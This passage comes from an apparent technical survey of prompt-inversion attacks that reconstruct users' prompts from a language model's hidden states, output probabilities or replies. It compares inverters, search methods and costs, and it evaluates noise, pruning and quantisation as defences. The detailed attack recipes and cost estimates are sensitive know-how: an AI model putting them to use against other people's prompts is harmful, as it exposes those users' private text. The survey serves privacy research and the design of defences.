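The methods described so far start from scratch for every prompt, and they need at least some of the weights of the layers they invert. An attacker can instead run their own text through the system, record the hidden states, and train a second model, called an inverter, to predict the text from the states. Recovering someone else's prompt then takes little more than one pass through the inverter.

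Trained inverters suit black-box attackers and anyone who wants to recover thousands of prompts. But the attacker needs training text and enough queries to get its hidden states, and usually has to train a new inverter for each model and layer. The inverter also learns what prompts tend to look like from its training text, so it does worse on text that differs from it.

### One hidden state at a time

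Luo, Yu and Xiao built an inverter that predicts each token from the hidden state at its own position and ignores all the others. It relies on the pattern in their dog and cat example, where each state mostly reflected its own token. They write the state at position $i$ as

$$A_i = g(x_i) + \epsilon(x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}),$$

where $g$ depends only on the current token and $\epsilon$ is a much smaller shift caused by the tokens before it. To check this, they ran Wikipedia text through Llama-3.2 and plotted the states for "the", "and", "one" and "which". The states for each word formed a cluster, wherever in the text the word appeared, and the clusters were much farther apart than the states within them.

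The formula is a simplification, because the current token's query also affects what attention takes from earlier tokens. Residual connections are a likely reason it works so well, since the layers only add to each token's embedding.

The inverter is a six-layer feed-forward classifier that takes one hidden state and scores every token in the vocabulary. About 200 examples of each token are enough to train it well. Since it processes each position separately, it has no length limit, and a wrong token at one position can't cause errors at others. On a set of prompts containing names and dates, it recovered between 81% and 98% of tokens, compared with between 11% and 34% for two older inverters that generate whole sentences.

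### Less text, fewer queries

The attack is simplest when the attacker has unlimited queries and training text similar to the victim's prompts, because they then only have to train the classifier.

If the training text is of a different kind from the victim's, some of the victim's tokens may never occur in it. A classifier trained on Wikipedia recovered 98% of tokens in other Wikipedia text from a late layer of GPT-2, but only 61% in the SQuAD 2.0 question set. About a quarter of the tokens in the questions were missing from the training text. Luo, Yu and Xiao addressed this by placing each missing token after 256 random stretches of text and running the results through the model. These sequences make no sense, but their hidden states resemble real ones closely enough to train on. This typically raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

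The most restricted attacker has no text and few queries. They shuffle the whole vocabulary into a random sequence and send it through the model, which gives one labelled state per token, or up to 16 if they repeat the vocabulary. A classifier needs more examples than this, so the attack has three steps:

1. For each observed state, find the few tokens whose labelled states are nearest, and let $d_j$ be the average distance to those of token $j$. Turn the distances into probabilities $p_j$ and compute their entropy $H$, a measure of uncertainty:

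$$p_j = \frac{\exp(-d_j/c)}{\sum_r \exp(-d_r/c)}, \qquad H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j.$$

If $H$ is below 0.05, the method accepts the nearest token and adds the state to the labelled states. With two candidates, this requires a probability of about 99% for the nearer one.

2. Train the classifier on the enlarged collection, and accept its predictions where it is similarly certain. Repeat this several times.
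3. Fill the remaining gaps with the help of an ordinary language model such as GPT-2, which picks the most natural sequence from the five nearest tokens at each position.

The table shows token accuracy. The middle layer is just past halfway through each model.

| Attacker | Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar text | GPT-2 | 99.7% | 99.1% | 94.1% |
| Different text | Phi-3.5 | 97.4% | 84.4% | 80.7% |
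| Different text | Llama-3.2 | 92.1% | 89.5% | 81.1% |
| Different text | GPT-2 | 92.6% | 91.4% | 83.9% |
| Different text | BERT | 98.3% | 95.8% | 86.0% |
| No text, 1 state per token | Phi-3.5 | 92.1% | 40.4% | 13.9% |
| No text, 1 state per token | Llama-3.2 | 87.5% | 51.2% | 12.7% |
| No text, 16 states per token | Phi-3.5 | 100.0% | 59.6% | 30.6% |
| No text, 16 states per token | Llama-3.2 | 95.0% | 70.1% | 33.4% |

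Luo, Yu and Xiao summarise these accuracies as above 90% for attackers with text and typically above 50% for the attacker without it. With similar text, accuracy stayed above 90% at every layer they tested, but with different text it fell to between 81% and 86% after the last layer. Without text, accuracy after the last layer was between 13% and 48%, depending on the prompts and the number of queries.

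Prompts are harder to recover from later layers because the clusters spread out and overlap. They overlap less in BERT, which learned to fill in masked words, so its last state at each position has to encode the word at that position. A decoder-only model's last state has to encode the next token. When Luo, Yu and Xiao applied Phi-3.5's output layer to its last states, it predicted the current token 0.7% of the time and the next token 44.3%. This was slightly better than the attack without text, which scored 39.3% at that layer in the same test, but it requires the output layer's weights.

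The classifier and the language model help most when the clusters overlap. In a test on GPT-2 with eight labelled states per token, the nearest-neighbour step alone recovered 97.6% of tokens after the first layer but only 24.6% after layer 28. Adding the classifier raised recovery after layer 28 to 51.7%, and adding the language model raised it further to 58.6%.

For Phi-3.5, an attacker with similar text needs about 2.4 million tokens of queries, and one with different text needs 73 million. At GPT-4o's prices, the queries would cost about \$6 and \$183 respectively. The attack without text would cost between \$0.08 and \$1.28. These costs are rough estimates, because the prices are for a service that doesn't return hidden states.

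An attacker who can still query the model after training could also correct many of the errors, although Luo, Yu and Xiao don't try this. In a decoder-only model, the attacker can run the discrete check by querying the model instead of using its weights, trying the classifier's next choices at each error until the states match. Correcting 20 errors in a 200-token prompt at three attempts each would take about 12,000 tokens, far fewer than training took.

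### Translating hidden states into text

Dong and colleagues treat hidden states as a foreign language and invert them with T5, a model often used for translation. Its encoder processes the whole input, then its decoder generates the output word by word. T5 can't process Llama's hidden states directly because they differ from its own embeddings in width and meaning, so a trainable projection module converts each state into a vector that the encoder can use. On states from the middle of GPT-2, this module improved F1 by 32.8%.

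The inverter was trained on Instruction-2M, a large set of short instructions, with hidden states from the middle of Llama-3.1-8B, and tested on three kinds of prompt.

| Test prompts | Average length | F1 | BLEU | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-2M, not used in training | 26 | 96.9 | 92.7 | 61.4% |
| NoRobots, general requests | 89 | 65.8 | 51.3 | 13.0% |
| SyntheticGPT, system prompts | 177 | 72.9 | 47.0 | 0% |

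On short instructions like those in its training data, the inverter did better than TBS, which needs the model's weights. TBS recovered 31.7% of such prompts exactly from hidden states at the same depth in Llama-2. The comparison is rough because the models differ.

Much of the loss probably comes from unfamiliar text. Exact match would have fallen on the longer prompts anyway, but length alone would have left F1 near 97. F1 instead fell by more than 20 points, and it was higher on the longest prompts than on the medium ones.

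Code prompts were particularly hard to recover. For longer prompts, Dong and colleagues trained the inverter on about 9,500 general requests from NoRobots. With states from Llama-3.3-70B, it reached an F1 of 90.8 on the 100 longest mental-health questions, but only 60.4 on the 100 longest coding problems. The output for one prompt with a database table was full of markers for unknown text. Dong and colleagues attribute this to a lack of similar training data. Such markers can also mean that T5's vocabulary has no entry for a character, in which case more code in the training data wouldn't help.

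They explain the dependence on training data with Bayes' theorem. The inverter looks for the prompt

$$\hat x = \arg\max_x\; p(A \mid x)\, p(x),$$

where $p(A \mid x)$ measures how well a prompt accounts for the hidden states and $p(x)$ how likely the prompt was to begin with. For exact hidden states, injectivity means that only the right prompt fits, so $p(x)$ shouldn't matter. But a trained inverter knows the first factor only approximately, and where the approximation is poor, it falls back on what was common in its training text.

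An inverter can tolerate a change in the target's weights better than optimisation can. One trained on Llama-3.1 and used on Llama-3 reached an F1 of 78.6 on mental-health questions. TBS, an optimisation method, reached only 27.5 when it used Llama-3's weights to recover prompts from Llama-3.1.

### Missing sentences and odd tokens

Two reconstructions with the same F1 can have very different kinds of errors. Optimisation with a final projection gives one token per position, and its mistakes are often tokens that don't belong, such as a Russian word in an English sentence. These can make the text hard to read, but the errors are easy to see and the rest of the text stays in the right position.

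The T5 inverter's output is fluent and has none of these stray tokens, but Dong and colleagues found that it sometimes leaves out whole sentences, especially from the middle or end of the prompt. Its output isn't tied to particular positions, so it can stop early or skip ahead. A reader might not notice the omission. An attacker who has the target's tokeniser can check for missing text by comparing the reconstruction's length in tokens with the number of hidden states, though this doesn't show where the gap is.

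The classifier of Luo, Yu and Xiao produces a third kind of error, in which it keeps every position but tends to replace a word with a related one. From the last layer of Llama-3.2, it turned a question about a Soviet "double agent" who was a correspondent for The Times into one about a "double editor" who was a journalist. In another prompt, it changed a computer that ran Vista into one that ran "Mercedes". These errors can be more misleading than odd tokens, because the sentence often still makes sense and only a fact has changed.

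### Inverters that see only probabilities or output text

Some attackers can't see hidden states and may have only the model's next-token probabilities or only the text it generates. Either can reveal a good deal about the prompt, but much less than the full set of hidden states.

The model computes all its next-token probabilities from a single state, the one at the last position. If $W$ is the output matrix, with one row per token, and $h$ is that state after a final normalisation, then

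$$\log p = Wh - c,$$

where $c$ is the same number for every token. A list of 32,000 probabilities therefore contains no more information than the 4,096 numbers in $h$. The attacker has roughly the last row of $A$ and none of the others. SODA works from this kind of evidence without training an inverter.

Output text contains even less information about the prompt. *Cross-Modal Prompt Inversion* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "50" when asked how many states there are in the USA. The same answer would fit "What is the result of 100-50?", so no inverter could reliably tell which question the user had asked.

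Dong and colleagues compared the three kinds of evidence on 479 short instructions to Llama-2. Logit2text (Morris and colleagues, 2024) predicts the prompt from probabilities, and output2prompt (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2024) predicts it from output text.

| Evidence | Method | F1 | BLEU | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states after layer 2 | Embedding Recovery | 88.2 | 74.9 | 52.6% |
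| Next-token probabilities | logit2text | 75.2 | 56.7 | 25.4% |
| Output text | output2prompt | 75.9 | 55.0 | 16.2% |

Using output text instead of probabilities barely changed F1 or BLEU, but it cut exact match by more than a third. The hidden-state result comes from a white-box search, while the other two come from trained inverters, so some of the difference between the hidden-state result and the others is due to the method.

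A later method, PILS (Nazir and colleagues, 2025), gives the inverter information from more than one state by combining compressed next-token probabilities from several steps of the model's reply. *PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) describes PILS's gains in exact recovery as substantial.

Ye, Zhu and colleagues first train an inverter on pairs of outputs and prompts, then improve it by reinforcement learning. For a reconstruction with BLEU score $b$, on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward is $b$ when $b$ is above 0.5 and $-(1-b)$ otherwise. They argue that this teaches the inverter to recover meaning instead of exact wording, but this is doubtful because BLEU measures only matching words.

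*An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the target model as half of the inverter. A trained encoder turns the output text into vectors, and the target model, with its weights unchanged, generates the prompt from these vectors. The encoder is first trained to give similar vectors to different replies to the same prompt, then trained on pairs of replies and prompts. The attacker sees only text but needs the target's weights to run the inverter this way, so the method isn't black-box.

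On Llama-2-7B, the method recovered an average of 10.4% of prompts exactly across eight sets of user prompts, compared with 4.0% for output2prompt. It matched output2prompt's performance with only 20% to 30% as much training data. System prompts are the hidden instructions that a developer gives a chatbot. To reconstruct them, the attacker could combine replies to eight questions, but the method recovered only 0.4% exactly, although its reconstructions were close in meaning to the originals.

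In the same test, logit2text recovered 0.05% of user prompts exactly, compared with the 25.4% that Dong and colleagues measured. The two tests used different prompts and probably very different amounts of training data. Ye, Hu and colleagues trained on 15,000 prompts from each set, whereas logit2text's original training set had 2.33 million. A trained inverter's exact-match rate is therefore hard to interpret unless its training data is known.

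Previous-Token Prediction, which Suhail and colleagues published in July 2026, doesn't need the target model's weights or probabilities. The attacker asks the target model to continue from each token in its vocabulary, reverses the resulting texts, and trains a new model on them from scratch. The new model learns to predict what came before a piece of text, so when given a reversed reply, it continues backwards into the prompt. One pass through the vocabulary of Qwen3-0.6B takes about 38 million tokens and roughly an hour on an A100. The attacker then fine-tunes the new model on a few hundred real prompts and the target's replies to them.

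On 100 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations, the method scored 64.8 for "exact match" on the chat version of Qwen3-0.6B, and output2prompt scored 25.4. The 64.8 isn't comparable to Dong and colleagues' 61.4% from hidden states, because it can't be the share of prompts recovered perfectly. A perfectly recovered prompt has an F1 of 100, so average F1 can't be lower than that share, but Suhail and colleagues report an F1 of 63.6. Their "exact match" may be a share of tokens instead of whole prompts.

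Previous-Token Prediction's advantage over output2prompt was in wording. Output2prompt scored slightly higher on ROUGE-L (69.9 against 67.0) and semantic similarity (89.4 against 86.1). When the replies came from a different model, Llama-2-7B, Previous-Token Prediction's exact match fell sharply to 17, while its semantic similarity stayed at 84.

The results suggest that fine-tuning matters more than Suhail and colleagues imply when they write that it mainly improves formatting. BLEU was 63.1 after fine-tuning on 400 ShareGPT prompts and only 25.8 after fine-tuning on 30,000 prompts from Instruction-2M. A small sample of the right kind of prompt seems to make a large difference, even though the method generates most of its own training data.

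They also fed the reconstructed prompts back into the target model and found that many produced replies similar to the originals. Such prompts are useful to someone who only wants similar replies, but a similar reply doesn't confirm that the prompt is the original. For one reply about competitors' prices, the inverter produced seven different questions, including the original. An attacker with only the reply can't be sure which one the user asked. If the attacker also had the hidden states, one discrete check on each question would identify it.

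## Accuracy, cost, depth and length compared

The results come from different models, texts, depths and scoring rules, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The closest thing to a ranking is a May 2026 test in which Fan and colleagues ran ActInv and four other attacks on the same model. Two other groups published narrower comparisons in the second half of that year.

### Five attacks on Qwen3-8B

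The target was Qwen3-8B, cut after its fifth block, with prompts from AlpacaEval and no defence. The score is the average of precision and recall, in per cent, and the times are for an RTX 4090.

| Attack | Prompts | Score | Minutes per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier (Luo, Yu and Xiao) | Full | 43.1 | 0.22 |
| TBS (Dong and colleagues) | Full | 88.3 | 7.43 |
| Search with a second language model (Qu and colleagues) | Full | 98.5 | 9.59 |
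| ActInv | Full | 99.5 | 7.20 |
| SipIt | Cut to a tenth | 99.69 | 4.92 |
| ActInv | Cut to a tenth | 99.65 | 0.78 |

Fan and colleagues conclude that prompt inversion is easier than earlier work suggested, since ActInv does well without training data or a second model. That conclusion is fair when the model is cut after five blocks. But they ran the competing methods themselves and don't give the settings, and there are signs that two of those methods could have done better.

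TBS ran for almost exactly as long as ActInv took to make 2,000 updates. An update takes about as long in both methods, so TBS probably made about 2,000 too. In Dong and colleagues' tests on Llama-2, TBS kept improving for 20,000 to 30,000 steps. Those tests were at deeper layers, and fewer steps may be enough at block 5, but TBS might have scored higher than 88.3 with more steps.

The classifier's 43.1 is also low for block 5 of 36. Using training text, Luo, Yu and Xiao recovered at least 84% of tokens even from the middle of their models, so Fan and colleagues may have trained the classifier on very little data. Its time of 13 seconds excludes collecting that data and training on it, but is still long for one pass through a small classifier, so it may include another step.

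Qu and colleagues' attack probably spent most of its extra 2.4 minutes on discrete checks, up to 720 of them for a 36-token prompt. An attacker could check all 20 candidates for a position in one batch and save much of that time.

The SipIt comparison is weak evidence about accuracy. AlpacaEval prompts average about 36 tokens, so the tenth of a prompt that SipIt had to recover is three or four tokens. For a prompt that begins "Why do some people enjoy", that is roughly "Why do some". SipIt's score below 100 is also odd, because it recovers every token when it has exact states and no limit on checks. Fan and colleagues must have capped the search, used an unsuitable tolerance or had some numerical mismatch in the states. The difference of 0.04 points between SipIt and ActInv is too small to mean anything.

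### The timings don't agree

ActInv's cost per token should be roughly the same throughout Fan and colleagues' paper, but it varies by a factor of about 30.

| Where the figure comes from | Milliseconds per token and update |
|---|---|
| Their estimate for a 100-token prompt | 0.2 |
| The measurement behind that estimate | 2.0 |
| The comparison, full prompts | 6.0 |
| The comparison, shortened prompts | 6.5 |

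At the measured rate, a 36-token prompt would take 2.4 minutes, not 7.2. A difference in models could explain this threefold gap, since Fan and colleagues don't name the model they timed and the comparison used one of their larger ones. But a difference in models can't explain why their 100-token estimate is ten times lower than the measurement implies.

The agreement between the last two rows is suspicious too. ActInv processes all positions together, and for prompts this short a graphics card spends most of its time reading the model's weights, which takes as long for four tokens as for 36. Shortening the prompts should therefore have saved little time, but it cut ActInv's time from 7.20 minutes to 0.78. Running several short prompts in one batch and dividing the total time by the number of prompts would have this effect. If ActInv was timed this way but SipIt was not, batching accounts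 for part of the sixfold advantage in the table.

### Does joint optimisation save work?

Fan and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for ActInv's speed. For a prompt of $n$ tokens and $T$ search steps, they put ActInv's computation at $Tn^2$ and SipIt's at $Tn^3$.

Let $c$ be the fixed cost of running the layers at one position, and $a$ the cost of attending to one earlier position. One joint update processes every position, so $T$ updates cost

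$$T \sum_{t=1}^{n} (c + at) \approx T\left(cn + \tfrac{1}{2}an^2\right).$$

SipIt searches for the token at position $t$ while the tokens before it stay fixed. If it reruns the whole prefix at every step, the total is

$$T \sum_{t=1}^{n} \left(ct + \tfrac{1}{2}at^2\right) \approx T\left(\tfrac{1}{2}cn^2 + \tfrac{1}{6}an^3\right),$$

which contains the $Tn^3$ in their argument.

But SipIt doesn't have to rerun the prefix. Under causal attention, the token at position $t$ can't affect the keys and values of earlier positions, so the attacker can compute those once and store them. Each step then runs the layers only at position $t$ and takes $c + at$ compute. The same holds for gradient steps, because the stored keys and values are constants. The total over all steps is the same as for joint optimisation, which therefore loses its factor-of-$n$ advantage.

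Caching the prefix's keys and values doesn't change the answer either, apart from rounding. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) describes them as derived quantities that make a model faster but add no information. Thomas and colleagues had already used this kind of caching to speed up their token-by-token attack.

The powers of $n$ are also misleading because attention accounts for little of the work in ordinary prompts. A block of Qwen3-8B has about 190 million weights, so $c$ is roughly 380 million operations, while $a$ is only about 16,000. Attention takes less computation than the rest of the block until a position has more than 20,000 tokens before it, and in a 36-token prompt it accounts for about 0.1% of the work. Joint optimisation and cached token-by-token recovery therefore both scale almost linearly with length for ordinary prompts.

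Measured running times grew roughly in proportion to prompt length, more slowly than in theory. ActInv took 9.2 times as long on prompts ten times as long, when it would have taken 100 times as long under $n^2$ scaling. Nikolaou and colleagues needed an average of 28 seconds for 20 tokens of GPT-2 text and between 107 and 146 seconds for 100 tokens, about four to five times as long. Under $n^3$ scaling, the longer prompts would have taken 125 times as long.

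### Parallel computation and early stopping

With a cache, the two methods differ in how many steps they take and how many they can take at once. ActInv always makes 2,000 updates, each covering the whole prompt. SipIt tests candidates for each token and stops as soon as one passes its check. In Nikolaou and colleagues' tests on two larger models, this happened after about 0.2% of the vocabulary, which would be about 300 candidates per token for Qwen3-8B.

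SipIt must also choose each candidate before checking it, and Nikolaou and colleagues note that their linear bound counts only the checks. The gradient rule ranks the whole vocabulary by distance after every update. For Qwen3-8B's 151,936 tokens, each ranking takes about 1.2 billion operations, compared with the 1.9 billion needed to run one token through five blocks. ActInv ranks the vocabulary only once per position, at the end.

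Even with the ranking, SipIt would need only about a quarter as much arithmetic as ActInv for each recovered token. But a 36-token prompt would take SipIt about 11,000 sequential rounds, compared with 2,000 for ActInv. ActInv should therefore finish several times sooner on a graphics card that is mostly idle when it processes a single token.

This advantage depends on the attacker inverting one short prompt at a time. Someone with thousands of stored prompts could run SipIt on many of them in parallel and use the GPU fully. Total arithmetic would then matter more than the number of rounds, and SipIt should need less computation. The advantage should also shrink for very short prompts, because SipIt should need fewer rounds than ActInv below about seven tokens. Yet SipIt was six times slower in the test with three or four tokens, which may be due to batching, as above, or to slow code.

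Trying every token may beat both methods at this depth. Running all 151,936 candidates through five blocks takes about $3 \times 10^{14}$ operations, or two seconds at an RTX 4090's peak 16-bit speed. At a third of that speed, I estimate that checking the whole vocabulary at all 36 positions would take three to four minutes, half of ActInv's time, and with exact states it would recover every token. Nobody has published such a test on Qwen3-8B. The running time grows with the number of layers, so exhaustive search would lose this advantage if the cut were deep.

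### How depth affects each method

ActInv is the only attack that Fan and colleagues tested at more than one depth. They used Qwen3-0.6B and zeroed the half of each state's entries with the smallest absolute values, because otherwise the attack was too successful for differences to show. Precision and recall are in per cent.

| Blocks inverted | AlpacaEval precision | AlpacaEval recall | AlpacaEval ROUGE-L | iCliniq precision | iCliniq recall | iCliniq ROUGE-L |
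|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.8 | 98.9 | 1.00 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 99.3 | 97.0 | 1.00 | 99.6 | 98.5 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 95.8 | 91.1 | 0.94 | 98.4 | 95.3 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 92.9 | 85.5 | 0.93 | 96.9 | 91.2 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 86.1 | 77.1 | 0.91 | 93.8 | 85.2 | 0.94 |
| 7 | 77.7 | 69.8 | 0.87 | 86.8 | 75.8 | 0.89 |

Each extra block from the fourth onwards lowered recall on AlpacaEval by five to nine points. The pruning caused much of this drop. At five blocks, recall on undefended states was 98.5%, 13 points higher than with pruning, so ActInv's recall on undefended states after seven blocks would probably be well above 70%.

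Accuracy held up better on the medical conversations in iCliniq, although they are three times as long. Fan and colleagues suggest that medical terms have more isolated embeddings and are therefore easier to tell apart.

At seven blocks, ROUGE-L was higher than both precision and recall, which is impossible if all three measures are computed from the same tokens. Some errors may be harmless to a reader. Fan and colleagues print a reconstruction from pruned states in which several wrong tokens are variants of the right word, such as "ofbeing" for "of being" or "Other" for "other".

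They attribute the decline to deeper blocks losing information about the input and to the search becoming harder. The second reason seems more important, because Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem implies that the full states still identify the prompt at any depth, and other attacks have recovered prompts from much deeper layers. Seven blocks are only a quarter of Qwen3-0.6B. Qu and colleagues inverted 64 of Llama-65B's 80 layers and still recovered 87.5% of tokens, and Thomas and colleagues recovered 99.7% of prompts perfectly after layer 26 of the 32 in Llama-3.1-8B.

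Both of those attacks use discrete checks, which probably explains much of the difference. A check runs the layers forwards from a real token, so extra layers make it slower but don't make the right token fit worse. A free search has to send gradients back through all the layers and end near the right embedding. TBS, which has no check, reached the last layer of Llama-2, but with an F1 of only 56.0.

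Politis and Pappas measured how the accuracy of a direct search with one final projection changes over nearly the full depth of GPT-2 Small. In one version of the test, the search recovered 59% of tokens after the first layer, 67% after the second, 51% after the sixth and 19% after the eleventh. The test was harsh because it allowed only 128 updates and compressed each state from 768 numbers to between 64 and 256. The results make a steep decline plausible for ActInv too, but an undefended test on the deep layers of a larger model would be far better evidence.

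### Independent tests

No independent group has yet published a test of ActInv against the other attacks. In July 2026, Słowikowski and Majewski found that SipIt's released code was faster and more accurate than a search that commits to each token only once. In October, Politis and Pappas tested their own version of SipIt against an attack that needs no gradient search (*What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models*, 2026).

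The attacker runs 32 short public documents through the model and fits a linear map from each hidden state to the embedding of its token. For a new prompt, the map turns each observed state into an estimated embedding, and the 32 nearest tokens become the candidates. The attacker then tests the candidate tokens from left to right, keeping the two partial texts that best fit the observed states at each step.

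They ran both attacks on 256 passages of 32 tokens from Wikipedia, using ten fine-tuned copies of GPT-2. The attacker had either the original public weights or the exact fine-tuned ones. The last column gives results from Politis and Pappas for BiSR, an attack by Chen and colleagues (2024) that refines the output of a trained inverter. BiSR has an advantage because it also has access to the gradients that the server returns during training. All figures are percentages of tokens.

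| Layer | Weights | SipIt, 32 steps per token | SipIt, 128 steps | Linear map with checks | BiSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Public | 93.9 | 97.4 | 97.4 | 96.2 |
| 3 | Exact | 95.2 | 98.9 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
| 6 | Public | 91.5 | 95.2 | 94.2 | 93.2 |
| 6 | Exact | 93.8 | 98.1 | 94.8 | 98.3 |

SipIt's guarantee does not hold here because this version limits the number of steps and returns the best token it has tried when they run out. When the attacker had the exact weights, raising the limit from 32 to 128 steps recovered more than two thirds of the missing tokens. At layer 6, SipIt scored about three points lower with the public weights than with the exact ones, even though the client had fine-tuned the model on only 128 short documents.

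The linear map did almost as well with very little computation. All the attacks in the experiment took an average of about 1.5 seconds per passage. Like Luo, Yu and Xiao's classifier, the map works because each state mostly reflects its own token. The discrete checks matter a great deal, however. In a separate test at layer 6, a similar map recovered only 63% of Wikipedia tokens when the attacker took the nearest token without these checks.

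Accuracy also depends on the text. In that separate test, the map recovered 65% of tokens in Python code and every token in clinical notes that Politis and Pappas had generated from templates. Scores from different papers can therefore differ by tens of points just because the papers used different texts.

With public weights at layer 6, the linear-map attack recovered 94.2% of tokens but only 13.7% of passages exactly. It got the first token wrong in almost half of all reconstructions, and these mistakes made up about a quarter of its errors. In a third of those cases, the only mistake was a leading space. Testing the whole vocabulary at the first position would take little compute and should remove most of these first-token errors.

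SipIt did less well on a larger model. Politis and Pappas recovered between 77% and 85% of tokens on the chat version of Mistral-7B after layers 1, 4 and 8, using only ten documents in each test. Nikolaou and colleagues recovered every token from a 4-bit copy of the base model, which is the same size, so the lower figures may come from a limit on the search other than model size.

### The methods side by side

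Length is the least tested of the four factors. Most experiments used prompts of between 10 and 200 tokens, while people often give chat models whole documents. Only Dong and colleagues tested prompts thousands of tokens long. A longer prompt gives every method more hidden states to work with, but it also gives left-to-right methods more chances to make an early mistake. Joint methods need more memory as prompts grow, because they store intermediate values for every position to compute gradients.

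All the methods in the table need the hidden state at every position. "Weights" means the weights of the layers under attack.

| Method | Access | Extra resources | Deepest test | Longest prompts | Guarantee | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActInv | Weights | None | 7 of 28 blocks | Average of 112 tokens | None | Variant of the right word, or a stray token |
| TBS | Weights | None | 32 of 32 layers | 4,112 tokens | None | Token from another language |
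| Qu and colleagues | Weights, or base weights for a LoRA model | Second language model | 64 of 80 layers | Over 100 words | None with short candidate lists | Opening words, names and codes |
| SipIt | Weights | None | Last layer of GPT-2 | 200 tokens | Exact, given exact states and unlimited checks | None, unless the search is capped |
| Thomas and colleagues | Weights | Second language model, tuned threshold | Layer 26 of 32 | Over 200 tokens | None | Odd formatting, repeated words |
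| Late commitment (Słowikowski and Majewski) | Weights | None | Last layer of GPT-2 | 10 tokens | None | Common function words |
| Linear map with checks (Politis and Pappas) | Weights | 32 short public documents | 6 of 12 layers | 32 tokens | None | First token |
| Classifier (Luo, Yu and Xiao) | Queries | Usually training text | Last layer | No built-in limit | None | Related word that changes a fact |
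| T5 inverter (Dong and colleagues) | Queries | Large training set | Middle layers | Several hundred tokens | None | Missing sentences |

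## How noise, pruning and quantisation affect recovery

Most of the results so far come from exact hidden states. A client could alter the states before sending them by adding random noise, setting some entries to zero (pruning) or rounding entries to fewer bits (quantisation). A large enough change makes the right token fit no better than other candidates. But the server computes the model's answer from the same altered states, so the answer gets worse too.

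### Why noise often hurts the answer first

The attacker knows that the prompt consists of tokens from a fixed list, so choosing the closest token removes small errors completely, whereas the model's remaining layers pass them on. Luo, Yu and Xiao also point out that language models were trained on embeddings without noise.

Random noise is inefficient as well. Suppose the client adds independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each of the $d$ entries. The noise vector has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, but only its component along the line between two candidates' states can make the attacker confuse them. That component has standard deviation $\sigma$, however large $d$ is. If the two states are a distance $D$ apart, an attacker who picks the closer one is wrong with probability

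$$\Phi\left(-\frac{D}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

In GPT-2 Small, the smallest gap that Nikolaou and colleagues measured between the last-layer hidden states of 1,000 continuations of a prompt averaged 4.64. Noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ has a length of about 14, six times the margin in SipIt's robustness theorem. But the chance of confusing two tokens whose hidden states are 4.64 apart is about two in a million at that noise level, and it rises to 12% at $\sigma = 2$. The attacker can also average out the noise if the client sends the same prompt several times with fresh noise.

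Token embeddings are also far apart, which helps attacks that project a vector to a token. Ye, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction Attack-Resistant Inference Paradigm for LLM Cloud Services*, mixed the embeddings of randomly chosen tokens in random proportions. In all four models they tested, the embedding nearest to a mixture of up to eight tokens almost always belonged to one of those tokens.

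### Altering the states on 60 layers of Llama-65B

Qu and colleagues had every participant alter the states before passing them on, then ran their attack on airline reviews. They measured the quality of the model's output by its perplexity under Llama-7B. A perplexity of 10 means that Llama-7B's predictions of the next token are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

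| Change to the states | Token accuracy | Names recovered | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 66.1% | 4.8 |
| Noise, $\sigma = 0.1$ | 87.7% | not given | not given |
| Noise, $\sigma = 1$ | 79.5% | not given | 14.2 |
| Rounding to 8 bits | 78.9% | 50.9% | 10.2 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 28.9% | 0.6% | 28.3 |

Only 4-bit rounding gave real protection, and it made perplexity six times as high. The damage from 8-bit rounding is surprisingly large, likely because a few entries in a hidden state are often far larger than the rest. A single scale for the whole vector then rounds most of the other entries to a handful of values. Separate scales for small groups of entries would probably harm the answers less, but they would also protect the prompt less.

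### Four defences against a trained inverter

Dong and colleagues tested their T5 inverter on states from layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. They judged the attack mainly by how similar in meaning the reconstruction was to the original, on a scale up to 100. They measured the model's usefulness with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

- **Quantised weights.** Rounding the model's weights to 8 or 4 bits hardly affected the attack. Only the 4-bit version lowered the MMLU score, and only slightly.
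- **Dropout.** The client set a random share of the entries to zero and scaled up the rest. At 70% or more, MMLU fell almost to guessing, while similarity stayed above 70.
- **Noisy input embeddings.** Noise of 0.01 pushed MMLU below 40% and left the attack almost unaffected. Noise of 0.05 stopped the attack but reduced MMLU to guessing.
- **Laplace noise on the states.** As the noise decreased, the attack recovered sooner than the model did. Noise mild enough to keep most of the MMLU score didn't hinder the attack.

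The Laplace noise comes from differential privacy, which limits how much any one input can change the probability of an output. The limit is a factor of $e^\epsilon$, so a small $\epsilon$ means strong privacy. The mild setting in this test had $\epsilon = 5{,}000$, which is too large to give a useful privacy guarantee.

TBS recovered nothing meaningful even at the lowest level of Laplace noise tested. A search that works on exact states can therefore be more sensitive to noise than an inverter, and a defence that stops one attack may not affect another.

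### The same noise on two models

Fan and colleagues ran ActInv on states from the fifth block and had GPT-4o score the model's answers from 0 to 4 on five criteria. The table gives precision on AlpacaEval and the average score.

| Noise | Qwen3-0.6B precision | Qwen3-0.6B score | Falcon3-1B precision | Falcon3-1B score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 99.8% | 3.16 | 96.4% | 2.47 |
| 0.1 | 94.5% | 2.64 | 95.6% | 1.98 |
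| 1 | 3.6% | 0.54 | 78.7% | 0.53 |

Noise of 1 ruined both models' answers but protected only Qwen3's prompts. With Falcon3, the user would have received a useless answer while the server could still read most of the question. A difference in the size of the hidden states can't fully explain this, since it should also have preserved Falcon3's answers. Fan and colleagues don't explain the contrast between the models, but it means that testing a noise level on one model teaches us little about its effect on another.

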